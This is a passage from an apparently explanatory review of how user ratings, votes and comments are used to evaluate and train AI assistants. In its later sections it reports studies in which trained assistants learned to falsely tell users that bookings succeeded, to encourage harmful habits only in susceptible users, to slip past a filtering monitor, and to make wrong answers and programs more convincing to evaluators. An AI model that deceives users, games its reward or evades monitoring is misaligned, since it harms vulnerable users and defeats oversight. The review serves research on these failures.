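Another approach still asks users to rate the answer, but only after they know how it turned out. Suppose a shopper wants a television that plays 3D films, and the listing for a cheap model doesn't say whether it can. One assistant bluffs and says yes, which is true half the time. The shopper rates this answer 5 out of 5 when reading it, but after delivery the rating stays at 5 or drops to 1, for an average of 3. Another assistant admits that it doesn't know and recommends a more expensive television that definitely plays 3D films. The shopper rates that answer 4 both times. Training therefore rewards the bluff if it uses the immediate ratings, but the honest answer if it uses the later ones.

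Waiting for real deliveries would make training very slow, so in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences. After the assistant gives advice, a language model describes what plausibly happens next, such as the shopper buying the television and discovering that it can't play 3D. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome, and the assistant trains on that rating. In their training experiments, a language model also played the evaluator.

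Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate feedback could make the simulated customers more satisfied while serving them worse. Training on hindsight feedback produced advice that served them better. In a study with real people, those who used the hindsight-trained shopping assistant made choices that suited their needs better, and they regretted fewer of those choices.

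Their mathematical analysis suggests that the method can help even if the outcomes are simulated using the assistant's own model of the world. An assistant that expects the cheap television to disappoint the shopper would then simulate that disappointment, so it couldn't gain by raising false hopes. But if the assistant wrongly believes that the television plays 3D, the simulated shopper will be happy and training will reinforce the mistake.

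Shopping is also an easy case, because the buyer soon finds out whether the television works. To simulate the result of advice about a quarrel with a sister, the model would have to predict her reaction from the user's side of the story alone. The user's later judgement may be biased too. If the assistant has convinced the user that they were right, they might blame the sister when she stops calling and still rate the advice highly.

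Even in hindsight, users also usually know only how the option they chose turned out. A shopper who is happy with a television may never learn that a cheaper one would have done just as well. A simulation can show the evaluator both outcomes, but only if it has accurate information about both televisions.

A developer could check the simulation by asking a random sample of real users to rate the same advice a month later. If the same versions scored higher in both the simulated and real ratings for shopping but not for family conflicts, the developer would know to use the simulation only for shopping.

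## What ratings and votes from deployed assistants show

Deployed assistants collect far more feedback than any experiment, and it comes from people with real problems to solve. But a user who rates an answer has usually seen only that answer, so the rating can't show whether they would have liked a different one more or been better served by it.

### Thumbs ratings of conversations that may mislead

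Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people rate conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. For example, an assistant might agree that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word. The sample was 563,612 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of the full sample a thumbs-up.

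AI models read the conversations and graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The grades describe potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values. Over 95% of the AI grades were within one step of the human grade. This is a loose test because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, while the analysis of ratings divides the conversations between those two grades.

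Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had above-average thumbs-up rates for all three risks, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. Ratings were again above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice, or accepted a judgement, that didn't fit their own values.

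The method partly explains the low ratings. The researchers identified such actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret following the advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who acted against their values without noticing, or who never came back to complain, are missing from this group.

The high ratings after false beliefs better show the limits of what users can report. A user who thinks the assistant has uncovered a real plot will consider the answer correct and important, so the thumbs-up is sincere. Asking for more candid ratings wouldn't help, because the user can't report the error until something changes their mind. By contrast, a user who sends a message they come to regret may learn of the mistake within minutes from an angry reply.

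Signs that users had adopted false beliefs peaked at about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025. If all those users had recognized the problem and pressed thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate would have fallen by at most about one percentage point. A developer would have to examine such conversations separately to notice a change.

### The missing comparison

The above-average ratings don't prove that users prefer misleading answers, because someone who asks for help with a breakup may rate any reply generously. To learn whether flattery or overconfidence raised the ratings, researchers would need to know how similar users rate replies without it. The randomized experiments by Cheng and colleagues made that comparison for advice about conflicts, and participants rated the approving model higher. A real preference is therefore plausible, but the Claude data can't show how large it is.

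Timing could also explain part of the gap. Claude's thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. From June 2025 onward, the rate averaged about 83%. If most of the risky conversations came from June 2025 or later, their dates alone could put their rate as much as three points above the whole-period average that Sharma and colleagues used. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

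The study also found that mental health conversations made up a larger share of the ratings in months when more of them were risky, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weak evidence that risk attracts users, because any two quantities that rise steadily through the same year will correlate strongly.

A developer that trained directly on such ratings might reward the risky answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to endorse a doubtful belief or take over a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model labeled the answers that did either. Picking the preference model's highest-scoring answer from a larger number of answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was risky. The preference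 model didn't strongly favor risky answers, as the thumbs ratings might have suggested it would, but it didn't reliably penalize them either.

The labels were noisy, which could hide a modest effect. Some also seem debatable. In one example, a parent asks what to do about a toddler screaming because the television is off, and both answers advise keeping it off. The preference model gave 1.25 to the answer with direct instructions and 0.56 to the one that added that the parent knows the child best. The researchers' labels count the first answer as disempowering, but many parents would reasonably want it.

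### Who presses the button

People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, about a twentieth of the peak among rated conversations. The dates and some of the models differ, but a gap this large suggests that rated conversations are unusual.

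Suppose a million people use version B of an assistant, and half of them are delighted with it. Only 1% of users rate it, but delighted users are twice as likely to do so as the others. Delighted users who rate press thumbs-up, and the others who rate press thumbs-down. So 1.33% of the delighted users and 0.67% of the rest leave a rating, which produces 6,667 thumbs-ups and 3,333 thumbs-downs. The company sees 67% approval with a margin of error below one point, but only 50% of users are delighted.

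In general, if *p* is the share of delighted users and *k* is how many times as likely they are to rate, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *k* is the same for both versions, the better one still gets higher approval. If version A delights 55% of its users, it shows 71.0% approval, compared with 66.7% for B. But if B's warmer personality makes its delighted users 2.5 times as likely to rate instead of twice as likely, B shows 71.4% approval and overtakes A. The company can't detect this from the ratings, because it doesn't know how the users who didn't rate felt.

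Without any assumption about the users who gave no rating, B's 10,000 ratings show only that it delighted between 0.7% and 99.7% of the million. A small random sample can give a much narrower range. If the company picks 2,000 users at random and persuades 1,600 to answer, and 1,120 of them are delighted, the share among all 2,000 must lie between 56% and 76%. That range is still too wide to tell which of two similar versions delights more users, but each extra reply narrows it. The hearts and thumbs that Meta collects from users of its chatbots have the same weakness as Claude's ratings.

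### Feedback that users type

Many people who ignore the rating button complain in the conversation itself. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. One came from Arena, where visitors mostly test models, and the other, WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In about a hundred conversations that the researchers labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

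Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before users' praise as before their criticism, so they weren't a major cause of complaints. Praise was a poor sign of quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some Arena visitors praised models for going along with harmful requests. A developer that trained on every praised answer would reward models for complying with such requests.

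Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users complained about, working from either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

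| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Arena | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, Arena | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on the easier test and hurt in all four on the harder one. Training on the complaints lowered Vicuna's WildBench score below its original 26.0.

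Some of the noise probably came from the automatic search for complaints rather than from the users. When Liu and colleagues tested the search on conversations they had labeled in full, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the messages that did.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice this. They found that judges often overlook answers fixed by a real user's correction, but nobody knows for certain which answers were right. They therefore also planted errors in 500 good answers, in four ways. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. AI models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's correction.

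With the correction, a large model fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without it. A small model improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. Yet when an AI judge compared the large model's two attempts, it chose the one written without the correction 37.8% of the time and the one written with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Choosing the attempt without the correction can be reasonable if both fixed the error and that one was better in other ways. But even when only the attempt with the correction had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. The judge seemed to be influenced by changes in style, though the corrections had mostly changed the content.

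A smaller test suggests how much useful information a thumbs-down leaves out. Telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, while explaining how to fix the error raised it to 80.8%. The first gain is about a third of the second. Feedback from real users would probably help less, because the simulated corrections were always right.

Poor judging can explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. When a reward model compared the rewritten answers directly, the version that used the complaint won 48% of the time if the reward model was given the complaint and 19% if it wasn't. Poor judging explains the WildBench results less well, because those requests came from other conversations, so no complaint was withheld from the grader.

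A better explanation may be that many corrections apply to only one person, so a complaint can be very useful for fixing one answer but poor training data for answering other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such corrections before testing real feedback, and they only revised the answer that the feedback was about, without training a model. If a model trains on one user's unstated wish for a vegan recipe, it may learn to guess at wishes that other users don't have. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that learning to infer unspoken intentions could make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

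### Votes between two answers

Arena users vote between two responses to the same prompt, a comparison that thumbs ratings lack. They don't know which models wrote the responses when they vote, so a brand's reputation should have little effect.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) how the site of that name turns votes into scores. Their method shows a pair of models more often if another vote on that pair would reduce uncertainty more. It then gives each vote on a frequently shown pair less weight, so that the choice of opponents doesn't distort the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates results for pairs that are rarely shown. If X beats Y in 60% of votes and Y beats Z in 60%, the formula predicts that X will beat Z in 69%. It assumes that a single scale describes the models, although X might be better at code and Z at poetry.

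To check vote quality, Chiang and colleagues took 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. Two graduate students acted as experts, spending three to five minutes on each contest and looking up facts. Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which the researchers describe as high.

Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because everyone usually picked GPT-4 Turbo. The figures in brackets are a rough estimate, ignoring ties, of how often two judges would agree if each picked GPT-4 Turbo at their actual rate but without regard to the particular answers.

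| Judges compared | Contests with Llama 2 13B | Contests with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| The two experts | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

Individual votes matched the experts' choices only somewhat better than chance, and in one case no better. The experts didn't always agree well with each other either.

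Voters and experts agreed much more closely on the overall results. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 81% of contests, and the experts did in 87% to 89%. On a chess-style scale, these figures give GPT-4 Turbo a lead of about 250 points among voters and 330 to 370 among experts. Random mistakes by voters would shrink the lead in this way but still leave the better model ahead, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that this check is weak evidence about close contests, where a shared bias could decide the winner.

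### Length, formatting and practice for the test

A preference for long or neatly formatted answers can bias votes. If two models are equally good but the wordier one wins 55% of votes, it will lead by 35 rating points. That is more than the 24 points between first and seventh place on the leaderboard in late November 2026.

In 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

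$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(s_i - s_j + \gamma\,(z_i - z_j)\big)$$

Here *z* describes an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type. The weights γ, which Arena estimates from all the votes together, measure how much each feature sways voters. In Arena's first analysis, length mattered far more than the other features. After Arena corrected for these features, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

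The correction counts words and headings, so it can't remove the effects of flattery or false confidence. It can also remove a justified preference, as when voters choose a longer answer because it includes a necessary step that the other left out. To learn whether voters prefer length itself or the added content, researchers would have to show people the same content at different lengths.

Developers can also tailor their models to Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test made from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. An AI judged the test, so the result isn't direct evidence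 about human votes. Some of the improvement may also be real for people who ask similar questions.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

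Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 identical copies of a model were scored with the same margins, the highest score would average about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed, so its best score would have reflected both luck and some real preference among voters. New votes on the top version would remove the luck, but not any bias that the voters share. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of Arena.

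### Rising standards

Arena visitors can also vote that both answers are bad, which is closer to a thumbs-down than to a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people's standards change. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models that did not change in that time.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% across all votes in the study, and it rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years. Voters had become harder to please, but in 2024, when they did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

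Votes from the same internet address also became harsher, so new visitors weren't the only cause. People might have started asking harder questions. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, type and difficulty of the requests, the monthly rise fell only to 1.63 points. Their data didn't include the text of the requests, though, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

Users' ratings can hide progress when their standards rise. By August 2024, an average model on Arena would have beaten an average model from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Over the same period, the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. A company watching only that share would have concluded that models hadn't improved.

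One remedy is to keep some old models in the test and measure how much more harshly people rate them over time. When Chen and colleagues used other models' votes to estimate the change in standards and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. Without such a reference, the rise in Claude's thumbs-up rate is hard to interpret. If Claude's users also became stricter, Claude improved by more than the ratings suggest, but the rate could also have risen because fewer dissatisfied users left ratings.

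### Satisfaction with whole products

Surveys can cover everything that affects a person's experience of an assistant, including its price, speed and design. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums, and used 237 of the responses to compare platforms. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.80 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 3.51 for Gemini and 2.95 for Llama. Satisfaction differed somewhat among the seven platforms overall, but no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

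The survey by Awan and colleagues was too small to establish their conclusion that users find the top three platforms about equally satisfying. With 45 people rating Claude and 139 rating ChatGPT, the 0.02-point gap between the two has a margin of error of about 0.35 points. The gap would have to be about 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. A larger survey may well show differences in satisfaction between these platforms.

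Even in this survey, users rated Claude higher than Gemini when asked specifically about technical and analytical tasks (4.00 versus 3.19, a statistically significant difference). Ratings of general satisfaction may obscure such differences because a fast, attractive product can make up for weaker answers.

The largest gap in overall satisfaction was between ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT, who rated it 4.16 on average, and those who had tried another assistant first, who rated it 2.82. People may become attached to the first assistant they use, or those who come from another assistant may be harder to please. Either way, a platform's average depends heavily on who its users are. About 72% of ChatGPT users had started with ChatGPT, while 29% of Claude users had started with Claude. If only 29% of ChatGPT's users had started there and each group's ratings stayed the same, its average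 would fall from 3.78 to 3.21 without any change in the product.

More than 80% of respondents used at least two platforms. A larger survey could therefore compare Claude and ChatGPT using only people who rated both, so that harsh and generous raters would affect the two scores equally. It would also need to record which assistant each person tried first.

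## Experiments that train models on user feedback

In most of the studies so far, researchers compared users' ratings of an assistant with something else, without changing the assistant. Training on those ratings changes the assistant so that it produces more of whatever earned good ratings. Two teams at Meta have tried this with real users and described the results in detail, but they disagreed about how directly to use the feedback.

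### Training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, a general chatbot, can press and hold an answer to react with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the chatbot to earn more of these hearts.

They chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to come back. One extra heart per ten answers on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-ups. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

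Next, the team built a reward model to predict hearts. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so they assembled a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, to give the model enough positive examples. The model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation before each answer.

The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open model. At each step, the chatbot wrote four answers to a request, a reward model picked the best, and the chatbot was trained on that answer. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotations, scored helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million requests for each.

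| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Assignment was random, so the training almost certainly caused the 28% rise, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 answers to 13. The smaller rise is less certain, with a range of 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is too narrow because it was calculated as if every request were independent, although one person may send many.

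Helpfulness scores fell by between 4% and 5% with the lower weight and by 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the version without heart training about 56% of the time. The trade-off was not much better with the lower weight, which produced about a third of the higher weight's extra hearts and a little over a quarter of its helpfulness loss. The number of hearts is too uncertain to tell whether those fractions differ.

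The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. They ended answers with a follow-up question about half as often. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again each time the user typed more. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

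The goodbyes explain little of the gain, although they are the most obvious fault. If messages containing "bye" still received hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Users who want company may be right to prefer a cheerful chatbot, so part of the increase could be a real improvement for them.

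### Why predicting hearts doesn't establish quality

The reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 requests. The chatbots' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in A/B tests. With only ten chatbots, the uncertainty range is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

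The predictions were also reasonably accurate after training. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, and users left 10% and 28% more hearts. In the simulated experiments on over-optimisation, the reward model's score kept rising while the simulated rater's fell. Here the real users responded as predicted, but the helpfulness score based on expert annotators fell. A reward model that predicted users' reactions more accurately would therefore not have prevented the drop in helpfulness.

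For the same reason, the correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real hearts is weak evidence that hearts are a valid measure of quality. Han and colleagues examined accuracy separately and found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended combining it with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety before a release.

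The paper also reports that, given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. This may not be evidence about quality, because the two messages came from different conversations, and some kinds of conversation attract far more hearts than others. A reward model could do quite well by detecting that a chat is about loneliness, regardless of how good the answer is.

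Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from ratings of separate answers instead of direct comparisons. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it as the better or worse one. The model's accuracy in choosing between two answers was only 3% lower than with training on direct comparisons. But each kind of request was equally likely to come with a better or a worse answer, so recognizing the topic did not help the model predict the label. Recognizing the topic does help predict whether an answer gets a heart, so the result may not carry over to hearts.

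### Another team's reasons for caution

Nie and colleagues, who worked on the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tried similar signals and decided not to use them directly as a reward. They found that predictions of users' reactions were an unreliable target even for increasing engagement, which they measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. This problem is separate from users overlooking factual errors.

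One problem is the timing of ratings. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan, and the chatbot asks about the budget before writing it. The user gives the plan a thumbs-up but doesn't rate the question that made it possible. A reward model trained on such ratings will score long, concrete answers higher than clarifying questions.

Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages are full of thanks and good wishes. The reward model then scores pleasantries highly, much as Han and colleagues' model did with goodbyes.

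The mix of positive and negative ratings also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognizing the activity. The model can also rely too much on the user's mood, because someone pleased with the previous answer is more likely to approve of the next one.

All four biases can appear even if every user is sincere, because the developer treats a reaction to a whole conversation as a score for one message. Asking users to choose between two answers at the same point in a conversation would largely remove the effects of activity and mood, since both answers would have the same context.

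For these reasons, Nie and colleagues gave user signals only a secondary role in choosing training examples. They scored several answers to a real request, giving annotators' preferences more weight than user signals, and kept the best answer if its score was high enough. Han and colleagues also selected the best of a few answers, but repeated this over roughly 10,000 training steps, so even a small preference for goodbyes could build up.

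Version 12 of the characters made the team more cautious about reward models in general. In conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, this figure was usually between 50% and 65%. In conversations from internal testers, version 12's figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, people used the characters about as regularly as before, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%.

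Version 12's failure is an example of over-optimisation in a real product, but not a direct example of training on users' ratings, because its main reward came from annotators' rankings. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Later versions stayed below that and engagement rose again, but a threshold based mainly on one failure may not suit other products.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on rankings up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch. On batches from the next three months, agreement was only 56% to 58%, not much better than guessing. A developer that keeps training against an old reward model may therefore be following preferences that no longer apply to users' current conversations.

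Training can introduce a bias even when the reward has been corrected for it. The team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not raise the chatbot's reward. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, probably because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A company that adjusts its ratings for style would still need to check the assistant's answers.

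The project succeeded by its own standard, since seven of the eight publicly released versions raised engagement. But people can use a chatbot more without being better off. The training also made the model worse at a task outside social chat. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Nie and colleagues' comparison model, a Llama model from the same family. This may not matter to someone chatting with a fictional character, but a developer would be unwise to train a homework assistant the same way.

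### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

Experiments on real people can't ethically test the worst things an assistant might learn from their ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users. A small Llama 3 assistant talked to these simulated users, who rated it. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

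In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This resembles the earlier example of an agent that hides its error messages, except that here the behavior emerged during training.

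Another setting imitated therapy. In the main version, most simulated users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while still advising everyone else properly. It could recognize them from background descriptions, which implied that they depended on the chatbot and were easy to convince. The assistant also learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

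The ratings of the other 98% don't prevent this if the assistant can tell the groups apart, because it then gets the highest average rating by giving each group what it likes. They would prevent it if the assistant had to give everyone the same advice, since encouragement would then get far more bad ratings than good ones. The company would see little sign of the problem in its totals. Even if every susceptible user switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by just two points, which the company would probably interpret as an improvement.

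Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. The assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before each training round helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and became better at talking users out of booking, which is harder for a monitor to recognize.

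The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings can affect an assistant, but not how many real people would give them. The assistant was also small by today's standards, although the researchers found similar harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the result. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices, and OpenAI said that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 update. Neither case shows an assistant singling out susceptible people, but assistants that remember earlier conversations have the kind of information needed to do so. A developer training on ratings should therefore check answers separately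 for users who seem dependent or distressed.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results of training. The judges were paid evaluators, not users with their own problems, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one of them trained on Arena users' votes. In the other, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests in a longer set. This imitated the evaluators, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

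Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question and ten minutes to judge a program. The last column covers cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier evaluators' judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
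| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. Evaluators found the trained models' invented evidence more believable and their arguments for wrong answers more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and many passed the evaluators' quick checks but failed the full set of tests.

Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with correctness at 0.49, a moderate validity similar to the 0.4 in the earlier examples. Training the model made its programs harder to judge. Evaluators were wrong about 31.3% of programs before training and 45.7% afterward, although they spent slightly longer on each one after training. A developer that had measured the evaluators' accuracy only before training would have greatly overestimated their accuracy afterward.

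But a later analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiment. The code cut most of the text from the passages before giving them to the model. For about 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. When the analysts repeated the original training, the model settled on one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. It couldn't become more accurate, so it could earn a higher reward only by arguing better.

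They then reran the version based on Arena votes, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, so most of the gain depended on the text they had cut. However, unlike the original model in their rerun, the newer model didn't become less accurate as its reward rose, so some of the difference probably came from the other changes.

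Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and only partly checked the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have limited information too.

The 2024 experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But its evaluators did accept more wrong answers, which shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can check an answer. The same situation can arise when a user asks about a contract after pasting in only its first page. The assistant can't know what the rest says, and a user who hasn't read it may rate a confident guess more highly than a request for the missing pages.

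### Feedback in words

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on written comments without first turning them into scores, to keep the detail that a thumbs rating leaves out.

One method trains a model to write an answer when given the request and a comment that the answer received. From many examples, the model learns which kinds of answer receive which comments. The user can then put a favorable comment, such as "correct and clear", in front of a new request, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive it. In a later stage, the model answers new requests this way and is also trained on the comments those answers receive.

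The researchers used a small Qwen model from Alibaba and mostly mathematics problems. The trained model had clearly learned to connect positive comments with good answers and negative comments with bad ones. On one test, it solved 68.5% of the problems when a fully positive comment preceded the request, but only 17.1% when the comment was fully negative.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote two comments on each answer. One imitated an ordinary user, who might say that the answer looked right and was easy to follow. The other imitated a professional reviewer and described the reasoning more precisely. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 27.0% before training, 32.8% after training on the user-style comments and 35.3% after training on the reviewer-style ones. The user-style comments therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that the reviewer-style comments did. With different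 training settings, reviewer-style comments raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that uses numerical scores.

That result is encouraging for casual feedback, but the experiment tests the wording of users' comments more than their knowledge. The same AI model wrote both comments together, so they probably reflected the same judgement of whether the answer was right. A person who can't solve the problem might sincerely write "looks right to me" about a wrong answer. The first stage of training also relied on known solutions, because the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for GPT-5-nano to comment on.

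Comments about style made training unstable even here. When the favorable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers became shorter, which earned more of the same praise. After the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew longer again, which probably helped with difficult mathematics because the model needs space to work through a problem.

Training on real users' corrections had more mixed results in the experiments by Liu, Zhang and Choi, perhaps because many corrections applied only to the person who wrote them. GPT-5-nano's comments on mathematics didn't have this problem, because a correct answer in mathematics is correct for every user.

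### Learning from accepted code

Developers of coding assistants could also use programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggested code as feedback. These decisions are a behavioural signal, not self-report, but a developer could train on them in much the same way. They have some advantages over hearts. Programmers make them many times an hour as part of their work, so far fewer answers are missing, and programmers often know what the code should do.

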